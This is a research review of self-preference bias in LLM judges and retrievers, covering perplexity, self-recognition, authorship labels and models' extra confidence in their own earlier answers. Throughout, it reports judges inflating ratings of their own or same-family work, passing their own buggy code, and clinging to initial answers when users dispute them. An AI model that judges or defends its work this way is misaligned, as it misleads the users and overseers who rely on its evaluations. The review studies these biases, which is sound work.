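To look for the cause, Wataoka and colleagues turned to the six judges whose token probabilities they could read. The test has four steps:

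1. For every pair of answers, calculate the judge's perplexity for each answer given the user's request, and subtract one from the other.
2. Sort the pairs into bins by this difference.
3. In each bin, count how often the judge picked answer A and how often the voters did.
4. Separate the pairs in which the judge wrote A from those in which it wrote neither answer, and compare how often it picked A in the same bin.

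The third step shows whether a judge is more sensitive to perplexity than people are. The fourth shows whether authorship affects the judge's choice beyond the effect of perplexity. A judge with some other reason to favour its own text would pick A more often when it had written A, even among pairs with the same perplexity difference.

Four of the judges (Vicuna 7B, Vicuna 13B, Koala 13B and a 12B model from the OpenAssistant project) leaned towards predictable answers more strongly than the voters did. These four picked answer A about equally often whether or not they had written it. Wataoka and colleagues conclude that "the essence of the bias lies in perplexity" and that judges prefer their own text because it is familiar.

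The evidence for that conclusion is limited. It leaves out GPT-4, the judge with the highest bias score. Of the four judges that fit the conclusion, only Vicuna 13B and Koala 13B had much self-preference to explain. A judge that doesn't favour its own answers will treat them like any others at every level of perplexity, so the results for the other two don't show what causes self-preference. A model's own answers are also usually the more predictable ones, so the bins in which they are less predictable must hold few pairs, and a difference there would be hard to detect.

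Wataoka and colleagues added Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 to make up for the missing strong judges. All of them were more sensitive to perplexity than the voters were. But Chatbot Arena's data had no votes on the Llama models' own answers, so the researchers couldn't carry out the fourth step for these models, and the conclusion depends on that step.

Wataoka and colleagues suggest a different explanation for GPT-4 itself. They propose that when two answers are of similar quality, an advanced model may choose the one that better fits the policies it has learned. In one of the pairs, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 explained that it could not see physical objects before giving its list, while GPT-3.5 simply gave a list. The voter and GPT-3.5 both preferred GPT-3.5's reply, but GPT-4 preferred its own.

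Training a model to add such disclaimers lowers their perplexity for that model and also leads it to rate them favorably. Its ratings and its perplexity would then be correlated without either causing the other.

### Self-preference that remains at low perplexity

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* includes a similar test on newer judges, the nine open models among the twelve it studies. For each judge, the paper sorts the outputs of all twelve models by their perplexity to that judge, splits them into quarters, and recalculates the self-preference ratio within each quarter. If perplexity is the whole cause, these ratios should be close to 1.

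Only the most predictable quarter of outputs is informative, because a judge's own outputs seldom fall in the other three. On LiveCodeBench, for example, the ratio is 17.63 in the third quarter, with an interval from 0 to 44, and 0 in the fourth. The table compares the most predictable quarter with the median of the nine judges' separate ratios over all outputs.

| Benchmark | Median ratio, all outputs | Ratio in the most predictable quarter | 95% interval |
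|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.17 | 1.48 | 1.10 to 2.61 |
| HealthBench | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.01 to 1.06 |
| IFEval | 1.06 | 0.94 | 0.89 to 1.03 |

The ratio for the quarter combines the nine judges, so it isn't strictly comparable with a median. Still, holding perplexity low did not appear to reduce self-preference on LiveCodeBench or HealthBench. Self-preference disappeared on IFEval, but it was small to begin with. The LiveCodeBench result is therefore the clearest evidence against perplexity as the explanation, though the lower end of its interval is only 1.10.

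The matching is also rough. The most predictable quarter of the twelve models' programs contains as many programs as three models produce. If nearly all of a judge's own programs fall in that quarter, they make up about a third of it, and probably the most predictable third. They would then still be more predictable than the programs they are compared with, and perplexity could account for some of the 1.48. GPT-5 is missing from this test for the same reason that GPT-4 is missing from the earlier one.

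Self-preference was more closely associated with length than with perplexity. When each judge's own outputs were sorted by length, this time for all twelve judges, the ratio on LiveCodeBench was 0.90 for the shortest quarter and 5.32 for the longest. The paper's explanation is that longer outputs are harder to evaluate. A judge that cannot find the bug in a long program may judge it by whether it looks right, and its own programs will usually look right to it.

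In the paper, judges also favoured the outputs of other models from the same family, which fits familiarity better than authorship as an explanation. On LiveCodeBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 1.78 for its own failures and 1.62 for those of Claude Haiku 4.5. Gpt-oss-120B was more lenient towards GPT-5's failures than towards its own, with ratios of 8.95 and 5.97 respectively.

Authorship alone cannot explain why a judge favours another model's work this much. Models from the same family probably write in similar ways, so their text should be fairly predictable to each other, although the paper's perplexity test does not examine them separately. They may also share blind spots, in which case gpt-oss-120B would pass a program with a bug it tends to miss, whether it or GPT-5 had written the program. GPT-5's bugs are subtle, which could also raise the figure of 8.95 regardless of family.

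### Preferences for a language

If perplexity explains why judges favour their own text, it might also explain the preference for English answers that Zhou and colleagues found. They tested this on multiple-choice questions professionally translated into 14 languages, and instructed the judge in the prompt to disregard the language.

Zhou and colleagues took more care than the other studies to separate the perplexity of a claim from that of its wording. The judge first answered each question freely, to show how it would normally phrase a reply. GPT-4.1 then rewrote both candidate answers in that style, so the answers differed only in the words that carried the claim. They calculated perplexity over those words alone. In the planets example, they would compare the perplexity of "Jupiter" with that of "Saturn" in the same sentence.

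M-Prometheus 14B, an open model trained to judge text in many languages, tended to prefer answers with lower perplexity. Its preference for the first answer had a correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4 with the difference in log-perplexity, so perplexity accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in its preferences. Only part of that is bias, because a model should give higher probability to a claim it has good reason to believe, and should also prefer that claim when it judges.

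At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was also more inclined to pick an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one. Zhou and colleagues compared a regression that predicts the judge's preference from perplexity alone with one that also includes the languages of the answers. Adding the languages improved the prediction most for languages with little training text, such as Yoruba, and much less for Chinese.

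These regressions may understate perplexity's role. Zhou and colleagues could not check all of GPT-4.1's rewrites by hand, and they acknowledge that errors in the perplexity values would lower the share that perplexity explains and raise the share credited to language. These errors may be worse in Yoruba, where the models were weakest. The study also concerns preference for a language, not a judge's preference for its own text, so it counts against the broader idea that a judge's bias towards familiar text is explained by the text's perplexity alone.

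### The same dispute over search systems

Researchers who study search have argued similarly about perplexity. Many search systems use a retriever, a model that converts a query and a document into lists of numbers and scores relevance by how well the lists match. Earlier studies found that retrievers often rank a language model's rewrite of a document above the human original, although the two mean the same thing. This is called source bias. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity-Trap*, argue that low perplexity causes it.

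In the first experiment, Llama 2 7B rewrote documents at several sampling temperatures. Temperature controls how often a model picks improbable tokens, so low temperatures produce more predictable text. Human annotators found little difference in quality between the versions. As the temperature fell, perplexity fell and the relevance scores of a retriever called ANCE rose. The correlation between perplexity and relevance was stronger than −0.8 on all three datasets. These correlations are between averages, so they hide the scatter among individual documents and make the relation look stronger than it is.

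The second experiment tries to isolate the effect of perplexity from that of meaning with a two-stage regression. The first stage predicts a document's perplexity only from whether a person or a language model wrote it. The second stage predicts the relevance score from that predicted perplexity. With a single yes-or-no variable in the first stage, the estimate in effect reduces to a ratio:

$$\text{effect of perplexity}=\frac{\text{mean score of rewrites}-\text{mean score of originals}}{\text{mean perplexity of rewrites}-\text{mean perplexity of originals}}$$

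If the rewrites score 0.3 higher on average and their perplexity is 2 points lower, the estimated effect is −0.15 per point of perplexity. But the calculation would also give −0.15 if the retriever's scores did not depend on perplexity and the rewrites scored higher only because their sentences were tidier. The method assumes the disputed claim that rewriting a document changes its score only by changing its perplexity.

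Wang and colleagues ran the regression for six retrievers on three datasets. In 10 of the 18 cases, lower perplexity significantly raised the relevance score. The effect was not significant in the other eight, and in two of those it had the opposite sign. They call the effect "relatively weak", but point out that even a small advantage can put one document above another in a ranking.

Wang and colleagues also offer a reason why retrievers would learn such a preference. Developers usually build a retriever by taking a model that has learned to predict missing words and training it further to match queries with documents. Under simplifying assumptions, including a linear output layer, they prove that the gradients of the two training objectives are aligned. For a relevant document, a small change that makes the text more predictable therefore also raises its relevance score. The proof covers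 only relevant documents and an idealised retriever, but it shows how predictability could affect a score meant to measure relevance.

Their proposed correction also tests the explanation. It estimates the effect of perplexity on relevance scores from 128 examples, multiplies that estimate by each document's perplexity, and subtracts the result from the document's score. If the explanation and the estimate are right, the preference for rewrites should end up near zero. They measured that preference as the difference in ranking quality between originals and rewrites, as a percentage of the average. Negative numbers mean that the retriever favours rewrites. On DL19, a web search dataset, the correction moved a retriever built on BERT (an older Google model) from −24 to +6, but it moved another retriever, ANCE, from −21 to +35. On a set of biomedical documents, it moved a retriever called TAS-B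 only from −73 to −37. The correction usually shifted the preference in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount.

Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, point out that nearly all the retrievers in the earlier studies had the same final training, on a large set of search queries called MS MARCO. They tested retrievers before and after this training. Before it, a retriever called Contriever favoured human text, scoring +19.9 on a set of scientific claims and +17.7 on a set of questions people had typed into Google. After it, Contriever favoured LLM-generated text, scoring −25.5 and −22.6. When they instead trained Contriever on the Google questions with human-written passages, its score on that set rose to +96.4. When they used rewritten versions of the same passages, it fell to −49.7.

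They then tested perplexity directly, using each retriever's own perplexity where Wang and colleagues had mostly used BERT's. For every query, they compared the human passage with its rewrite and checked whether the retriever gave the higher relevance score to the one with lower perplexity. The rates were close to or below the 50% expected by chance. Contriever's rate on the scientific claims was 42.2% before the MS MARCO training and 46.1% after.

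A retriever no longer predicts words, so Xion and Nejdl had to attach BERT's original word-prediction layer, which may fit a retrained model badly. A bad fit would add noise and push the rates towards 50%, so the test could miss a weak effect of perplexity, but noise alone would not explain a rate of 42.2%. The choice of retrievers also matters. Contriever was among the retrievers for which Wang and colleagues had found the least evidence of an effect, with no significant effect on two of their three datasets. The two studies may therefore disagree less about Contriever than about retrievers in general.

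Xion and Nejdl's training experiments are the stronger evidence. The same documents went from favoured to disfavoured because the training data changed, which is hard to explain if retrievers simply favour low perplexity. Retrievers are small models that match texts without reasoning about them, so the result applies only loosely to judges. But the experiments make it more plausible that a judge's preference for its own style comes from its training, as with GPT-4's disclaimer, and that low perplexity is a sign of that preference.

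### What perplexity explains and what it leaves over

The studies of model judges show that they rate predictable text higher than people do, even when the judge did not write it. They do not show that predictability causes the higher ratings, because none of them changed an answer's perplexity while keeping everything else the same. The temperature experiment on retrievers comes closest. An equivalent experiment for judges would word the same claim in ways that differ in perplexity and check whether the verdict changed.

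If perplexity does affect the verdict, a user who writes "Saturn's got the most" gets less credit than one who writes "Saturn has the most." The correlations for GPT-3.5 and M-Prometheus suggest that the difference is modest, and probably too small to matter unless the model is already close to undecided.

Low perplexity does not fully explain the higher ratings. Judges still preferred English at equal perplexity, and the open judges on LiveCodeBench still passed too many of their own failures even among the most predictable programs. Whether perplexity explains the surplus that Roytburg and colleagues found in some strong judges is still unknown. Recalculating that surplus at matched perplexity would be easy, because Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B are open models. The same test has so far been impossible for GPT-4 and GPT-5, the judges with the highest scores on two of the measures.

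## What changes when a model recognises its own answer or is told who wrote it

A judge may favour an answer because it identifies the answer as its own, using predictable wording as a clue at most. If so, judges that are better at recognising their own text should favour it more. A judge should also rate an answer higher when told that it wrote the answer, whether or not it did.

### Recognition and preference in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2

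The idea goes back to *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). The researchers took 1,000 news articles each from XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, two collections that include summaries written by people. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a 7B version of Llama 2 summarised the same articles. Each model then saw one of its own summaries beside one by a person or another model. In separate prompts, it had to say which summary it had written and which was better. The researchers averaged the model's token probabilities over both orders of the two summaries.

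GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from human ones, and GPT-3.5 struggled to tell its own from GPT-4's. All three models also preferred their own summaries. For any two of them, the probabilities each assigned to its own summaries added up to more than 1, so on some articles both models must have preferred their own.

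Panickssery and colleagues then gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 further training (fine-tuning) on 500 examples of picking out their own summaries, and both models passed 90% accuracy. Their self-preference rose roughly in proportion to their ability to recognise their own text, and training on one collection of articles carried over to the other.

To test whether the training had raised self-preference for some reason unrelated to recognition, the researchers also trained the same models to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, to answer "1" every time, or to answer at random. Recognition and preference followed the same linear relationship in these models, whatever the training. Fine-tuning had not improved the summaries in a way that would justify the stronger preference, since judges gave the new summaries an average preference of only 0.46 over the old ones.

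In a last experiment, they labelled each summary with its source, either correctly or with the labels swapped. On XSUM, swapping the labels reversed the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which favoured the summary labelled as their own. Swapping made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail or for Llama 2.

Panickssery and colleagues describe these findings as initial evidence that recognition causes self-preference. They do not claim proof, because a correlation can have another cause and they could test only a few alternatives. They thought proof would need tools, not yet available, for tracing causes inside a model. Their results also concern whole models, so they don't show that a judge preferred any particular summary because it recognised the summary as its own.

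The control models raise a further doubt, because learning to count vowels should teach a model nothing about authorship. If this training shifted recognition and preference together, both may depend on something else, such as the model's opinion of which summary is better. Roytburg and colleagues also found no surplus preference for GPT-4's own summaries on XSUM.

### Claiming the better answer

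*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* looks for the same link in newer models. Its nine open judges had to label each output as their own or not. The paper then recalculates the self-preference ratio separately for the judges' own outputs that they recognised and those they did not. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

| Benchmark | Ratio when the judge recognised its output | Ratio when it did not |
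|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| IFEval | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| HealthBench | 1.01 | 0.78 |

On LiveCodeBench the judges were too lenient with programs they recognised as their own (interval 1.75 to 2.02) and unusually strict with those they disowned (0.67 to 0.78). The paper takes this as support for Panickssery and colleagues, but the cause could also run the other way. A judge that overlooks a bug may both pass the program and claim it because it looks right.

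Models seem to claim text that they rate highly. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, tested 21 models on answers to 250 prompts covering summaries, general conversation, safety questions and code. They asked each model which of two answers it had written and, in nearly identical wording, which was better. The models that most often preferred their own answers were also the most accurate at recognising them. One rate accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in the other, depending on the type of task.

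Accuracy also depended on the strength of the model that wrote the other answer, as measured by people's votes on Chatbot Arena. Models were nearly always right when that model was much weaker, but did worse than chance when it was stronger. A model would do worse than chance against a stronger one if it claimed whichever answer was better, but should not if it recognised its own style.

This habit does not explain all the results. When St. Amand and colleagues estimated accuracy against a rival of equal strength, 21 of 23 judges scored above 50%, and 17 of those had confidence intervals entirely above 50%. Real recognition could produce this result, but so could a judge that overrates its own style for some other reason and then claims the answer it rates higher.

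St. Amand and colleagues also repeated the fine-tuning experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, gpt-oss 20B and Qwen 3 30B. After learning to claim their own text, the models chose it as the better of two answers more often, by a median of 25 percentage points. When they judged one answer at a time, the median increase was 7 points. Training could also make a model rank its own outputs higher on AlpacaEval. These results are stronger evidence than a correlation, because the training task did not involve judging quality. However, the models may simply have learned to pick their own text whenever they choose between two.

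### How well current models recognise their own text

Self-recognition can't explain much if models are bad at it. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. The models then had to say whether they had written each of the 2,000 texts.

A model that always answered "no" would be right 90% of the time, while the ten models averaged 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones. But accuracy can understate recognition. A model that answered "yes" for 80 of its own 100 texts and 180 of the other 900 would clearly recognise its own writing, yet its accuracy would be only 80%. A fairer measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's own texts that get a "yes" with the share of "yes" answers that are right. The model in this example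 would score 0.44, and one that always answered "yes" would score 0.18. All ten models scored below 0.30, so their recognition was poor by this measure too.

Bai and colleagues also asked the models which of the ten had written each text. They were right 10% to 11% of the time, which is about chance. On the longer texts, they named a GPT or Claude model 97.7% of the time, though those models had written only 40% of the texts. Their written reasoning often associated good prose with those families, which is again a judgement of quality. GPT-5 once reasoned that it could not be the author because OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5.

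Models from 2026 differ in how well they recognise who wrote a text. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) finds that models were not generally better at detecting their own text than text by other models of the same generation, though nine were, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked five leading models to name the author of each text without a list to choose from. The three best attributed almost every text by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. The paper notes that this fits reports of distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. If a Claude judge favours its own family's answers and makes this mistake, it might favour Kimi's answers too.

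Part of the disagreement between studies comes from their formats. St. Amand and colleagues found that models recognised their own text more accurately when they saw texts in pairs rather than one at a time, and when the text appeared in a user's message rather than as their own earlier reply. In the format closest to a conversation, where models judged single texts presented as their earlier replies, estimated accuracy against a rival of equal strength was within five points of chance for all 12 judges tested. If a user disputes an answer, the model probably can't tell from the wording alone that it wrote that answer.

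### How recognition may depend on perplexity

A model that recognises its own text may do so through perplexity, which many programs for detecting machine-written text rely on. Panickssery and colleagues point out that their judges had no explicit access to perplexity, but a model reading an answer computes the same next-token probabilities that it uses when writing. In principle, it could register that an answer is consistently predictable. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) treats a model's perplexity as the natural baseline for recognising its text. It also shows that a simple classifier can separate machine-written from human-written news summaries using the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it reads). This shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it when asked who wrote a text.

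A model might also compare a text with what it had been about to write. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can detect words someone else has put into their replies by checking them against their own earlier activations, and suggests that self-recognition may work similarly. This comparison is similar to measuring perplexity, since a model usually gives a low probability to a word it had not been about to write.

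Low perplexity is probably not enough by itself for a model to recognise its own text. In work by Ackerman and colleagues, described in *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025), the chat version of Llama 3 8B recognised its own text, but the base version, which has had no training as an assistant, did poorly. Both versions compute token probabilities, so training as an assistant may have taught the model to use them as a sign of authorship. Alternatively, the base version may just be bad at answering questions.

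If recognition works through perplexity, recognition and familiarity are hard to separate as explanations of self-preference. Panickssery and colleagues make the same point about length. If a model recognises its own text by its wordiness, then wordiness is part of how recognition works, not a rival explanation. The same problem weakens Wataoka and colleagues' case for familiarity. If their judges recognised their own answers by their low perplexity, holding perplexity equal would also have removed the effect of recognition.

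### The same answer with a different stated author

Changing the stated author while leaving the text alone cleanly separates the explanations. "Saturn's got the most" has the same perplexity whether a note after it names the model or the user as its author, because a token's probability depends only on what comes before it. A note before the sentence could shift the probabilities a little, but the stated author would still cause the shift. If the judge's rating changes, the difference in perplexity between a model's own text and other text cannot be the reason.

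Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, went further and removed the models' own wording. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each chose 20 items from a list of 200 ready-made story ingredients, such as a character or an event described in one sentence. Each model did this 30 times, giving 300 selections in total. The models' choices differed enough that a simple classifier correctly identified which model had made a selection in 50.7% of cases.

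The ten models first rated all the selections without labels, from 1 to 7, on originality, coherence and two other qualities. Seven rated their own selections higher on average than the other models'. Kimi K2.6 had the widest gap, at 4.88 against 3.79, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. Chae and colleagues therefore used a regression that adjusts for how strict each judge is and how good each model's selections are. Judges still gave their own selections 0.18 points more. This advantage fell to 0.003 (interval −0.05 to 0.06) when the researchers excluded Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which had given nearly every selection one of two adjacent scores.

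Judges differed greatly around that average. When the regression included all ten and allowed each its own degree of self-preference, the average was again not significantly different from zero, but the judges varied by 0.41 to 0.63 points around it, depending on the quality they were rating. Some may well have favoured their own selections while others marked theirs down.

In the second experiment, Chae and colleagues paired one of a judge's own selections with one by another model that the judge had rated almost equally. The judge then rated each selection twice, once labelled "your own selection" and once labelled as the work of "another language model", so half the labels were false. With three repetitions of each, there were 4,800 ratings.

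Selections labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher on average. The effect ranged from 0.29 for coherence to 0.57 for dimensionality (how far the ingredients depend on one another). Who actually wrote the selection made a difference of only 0.02, which was not significant. The table gives the change from the unlabelled ratings for seven of the judges.

| Judge | Labelled as its own | Labelled as another model's | Gap |
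|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 | 0.64 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 | 0.34 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 | 0.19 |

All ten judges scored selections higher when these were labelled as their own work than when they were labelled as someone else's. For six judges, the first label raised scores and the second lowered them. Claude Opus 4.7 showed only the increase, and GPT-5.5 only the decrease.

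Chae and colleagues repeated the test with 90 research proposals, which another model had rewritten in a uniform style. Labelling a proposal as the judge's own work raised its overall score by 0.20 on a 10-point scale and its novelty score by 0.24, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12. The effect was smaller than with the story ingredients. Neither experiment has a correct answer, and Chae and colleagues say it is unclear whether labels matter as much when there is one, as in the question about Saturn.

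They also argue that the unlabelled ratings are evidence against familiarity, because a model's own choices should be familiar to it and it did not favour them. This is weaker evidence than the label effect. The experiment removed the models' wording, which would normally account for most of the difference in perplexity between their answers, and nobody measured the perplexity of the selections.

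### When the label is a model's name

A judge told that an answer is "your own selection" knows that it is the author. A model's name has the same effect only if the judge knows that the name is its own. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked models to match positive and negative words to the names of two models. On the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o matched the words in favour of GPT over Gemini 98% of the time. When they used the same model through OpenAI's API, with no instructions saying what it was, the figure was 53%, close to chance. Adding a line saying that the model was ChatGPT raised the figure to 94%, and adding a line saying instead that it was Gemini lowered it to 0.2%.

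The assigned identity also affected practical judgements, but by much less. When told that it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o rated a job applicant who praised ChatGPT and dismissed Gemini at 5.17 out of 7, and one with the opposite opinions at 4.98. When told that it was Gemini, it rated the first 5.05 and the second 5.12. Instructions to be neutral barely changed the results, which Lehr and colleagues take as evidence that the models were not just playing a part. This evidence is not conclusive, because a model could try to be neutral and still answer in character.

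Naming the author can also bring the author's reputation into the judgement. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 rate blog posts under true and false names. The name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them, whatever the content. This would make Claude look biased towards itself and Gemini look biased against itself, even if neither model was influenced by the name being its own.

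In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) used four of his own documents instead of model-written text. He changed only the filename, so that a document seemed to come from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, one of two people or nobody. Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon gave 10,944 ratings of the writing on a scale from 0 to 10. Sonnet's scores were 0.10 points lower under its own name than under a rival's, Sol's were 0.04 lower and Argon's were 0.05 higher.

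The averages hide large effects on single documents. Sonnet's own name lowered the score of a book extract by 0.56 points and raised that of a sample exam answer by 0.75. Such effects also depend on how the text reaches the model. The name Claude raised the exam answer's score by 0.69 points in the main experiment, did not change it in a different software set-up, and lowered it by 0.28 when Popov uploaded the text as a file. In a second study of 90 model-written documents, he did find some preference for the judge's own work.

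Whether a model connects the label with itself may explain the difference from Chae and colleagues' results. When Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash which version of Claude they were, both answered Claude 2.0. Newer models may know their names better, but a name in a filename is still an indirect way to tell a judge that it is the author. A conversation is more direct, because the chat format marks the initial answer as the model's own turn and the alternative as the user's.

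## How seeing its own earlier answer raises a model's confidence

When a user disputes a model's answer, the model can still see that answer in the conversation. Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google Research and University College London tested whether seeing its earlier answer makes a model more confident in it, even without any new information about the question.

### An experiment in two turns

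In the first turn, Gemma 3 12B answered each latitude question with "a" or "b". For example, it had to choose whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak was 16.8 or 25.3. The wrong option was always 50% above or below the right one, and Gemma chose correctly about three-quarters of the time.

For the second turn, the researchers put the question and Gemma's reply back into the prompt and added a new message from the user. They varied three things:

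- whether the reply still contained Gemma's answer, or had "xx" in its place and a note saying so
- whether the fictitious adviser agreed with the initial answer, disagreed with it or gave no answer
- the adviser's stated accuracy, from 50% to 100% in steps of ten points

This makes 36 combinations. The researchers gave Gemma each of 2,000 questions once in every combination, and it gave a final answer each time. They measured its new confidence in the option it had chosen first, even if it had since switched. For example, if Gemma first chose "b" with 70% confidence and then switched to "a", the second measurement is the probability it still gave to "b".

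This experiment wouldn't work on people, because they remember what they just chose. Gemma had no memory beyond the text in its prompt, so when "xx" replaced the letter of its earlier answer, it had to answer again from scratch. If the adviser also gave no answer, the second turn contained nothing new about the question. Kumaran and colleagues use this case as their baseline.

### Fewer changed answers and higher confidence

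Averaged over all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when it could not see its initial answer and in 13.1% when it could. It never switched in the roughly 24,000 trials where its initial answer was visible and the adviser was silent or agreed.

Gemma's lower rate of switching when it can see its first answer is only weak evidence of bias. Gemma sampled its answers from its token probabilities, so a second sample could easily differ from the first. If those probabilities are 70% and 30%, two independent samples differ 42% of the time. A model that can see its first answer and has learned nothing since has little reason to sample again.

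In a regression over all 36 experimental conditions, seeing its initial answer raised Gemma's confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Kumaran and colleagues also compared Gemma with an ideal observer, whose confidence doesn't change when the adviser gives no advice. Without advice, Gemma's average confidence was 0.001 above the ideal observer's when the answer was hidden and 0.210 above it when the answer was visible.

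Gemma never switched when its earlier answer was visible, so its accuracy stayed at its first-turn level of about 75%. If its initial confidence also averaged about 75%, seeing the answer raised its confidence to about 96% with no gain in accuracy. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, a rise in confidence that comes only from having chosen the answer.

They found similar effects in other models. GPT-4o got 93% of the original questions right, so they moved the two latitudes much closer together for GPT-4o and for o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. The middle column below shows how much the rate of changed answers fell when the initial answer was visible, averaged over all advice. The last two columns show the difference from the ideal observer with a silent adviser.

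| Model | Questions per combination | Fall in changed answers | Confidence vs ideal, answer hidden | Confidence vs ideal, answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 2,000 | 19.4 points | +0.001 | +0.210 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 500 | 16.7 | −0.079 | +0.144 |
| GPT-4o | 500 | 15.3 | −0.154 | +0.136 |
| o1-preview | 150 | 24.5 | not available | not available |

The baseline is less neutral for GPT-4o than for the smaller Gemma. When GPT-4o could not see its answer, its confidence fell by about 15 points although the adviser had said nothing. The second message told the model that it could change its answer, which may have acted as a hint that the answer was wrong. The 29-point gap between hidden and visible answers therefore combines this loss with a gain of about 14 points when the answer was visible. The gain is the more relevant figure for ordinary conversation, where the answer is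 always visible.

A fifth model, a 7B chat model from DeepSeek, scored close to chance on the latitude questions, so Kumaran and colleagues tested it on divisibility by 8 instead. It changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed with it (47.2%) than when the adviser disagreed (33.7%). They concluded that it could not follow advice and did not analyze it further.

The effect extends beyond two-option geography questions. The researchers fitted a regression to Gemma 3 12B's answers on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions to which they had added four answer options each. Seeing its initial answer added about 1.4 to the log-odds of Gemma's confidence, enough to raise it from 50% to about 80%. Without refitting, the same regression also closely matched Gemma's confidence on multiple-choice mathematics problems. Kumaran and colleagues released these results as a preprint in July 2025,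 and a journal version exists.

### Copying, context and ownership

A visible answer could affect the model for reasons unrelated to the answer being its own. Most simply, the model might copy the letter without rereading the question. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked which of two two-digit numbers was even, a task the model always got right. In one condition they replaced the model's correct answer with the wrong one, so that the model appeared to have made the mistake itself. The model changed the planted wrong answer in 74.5% of trials but its own correct answer in only 8.8%, so it must have reread the question.

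This rules out pure copying only where the model knows the answer for certain. On an uncertain question, seeing the letter might still make the model more likely to repeat it. The 74.5% is also an average over all three kinds of advice, so it's hard to tell how much of the other 25.5% copying explains.

Another possibility is that models give more weight to the prompt than to what they learned in training, so an answer in the prompt would outweigh the model's memory of where a city is. Kumaran and colleagues made up 400 cities with four-letter names and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so the facts and any visible initial answer were both there. The model was right 76.0% of the time, about as often as with real cities. It changed its answer in 33.2% of trials when its initial answer was hidden and 17.2% when it was visible.

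The preprint's main text reports that this effect did not differ significantly from the one in the experiment with real cities, but a figure caption describes it as significantly lower. The share of changed answers fell by 16.0 points, compared with 19.4 for real cities, so most of the effect remained.

For the last check, the researchers told the model that the initial answer came from another language model of similar size. This time, seeing the answer made no significant difference to how often the model changed it. It did so in 33.2% of trials when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

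Kumaran and colleagues conclude that models have a drive to be consistent with their own choices. They compare this with a finding by Jazayeri and Movshon, who had people make a two-way choice about the direction of moving dots and then estimate the exact direction. The estimates were strongly biased towards the first choice. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that a model may similarly treat its earlier answer as a stand-in for the evidence that produced it.

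The attribution check has gaps. The message about the other model also said that that model's accuracy was unknown, which is a good reason to ignore its answer. The model may have trusted its own earlier answer without any favouritism, because it had some idea of how well it does on such questions. Kumaran and colleagues also report only how often the model changed the answer in this check, not whether the 0.21 rise in confidence disappeared too.

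### Why predictability alone does not explain the effect

The prompt for the attribution check, as printed, changes only the user's second message. That message comes after the model's first reply, so the reply's perplexity stays the same. If a predictable answer letter were enough to make the model stand by it, the effect would have survived when the answer was attributed to a different author.

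Predictability could still matter in combination with ownership. For example, a model might give extra weight to text that is both predictable and marked as its own. The experiment can't test this because one-letter answers hardly vary in wording. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether their account extends to conversations with free-form answers.

### The same answer in the model's turn and in the user's

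A more direct test of ownership puts the same answer in the model's turn and then in the user's, and asks for the model's confidence each time. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, Findings of ACL 2026) reports this test on six open models: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Qwen 3 4B and 30B, and Gemma 3 4B and 27B.

Their main test used MMLU questions, each with four options. They put all four options into the prompt one at a time, including those the model would not have chosen, first as the model's reply and then as part of the user's message. They measured confidence in three ways: the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether the answer is correct, a percentage it states, and its choice from seven phrases running from "very low" to "very high". The table gives the rise in confidence, in percentage points, when the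 answer moved from the user's turn to the model's.

| Measure of confidence | Average of six open models | Smallest rise | Largest rise | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
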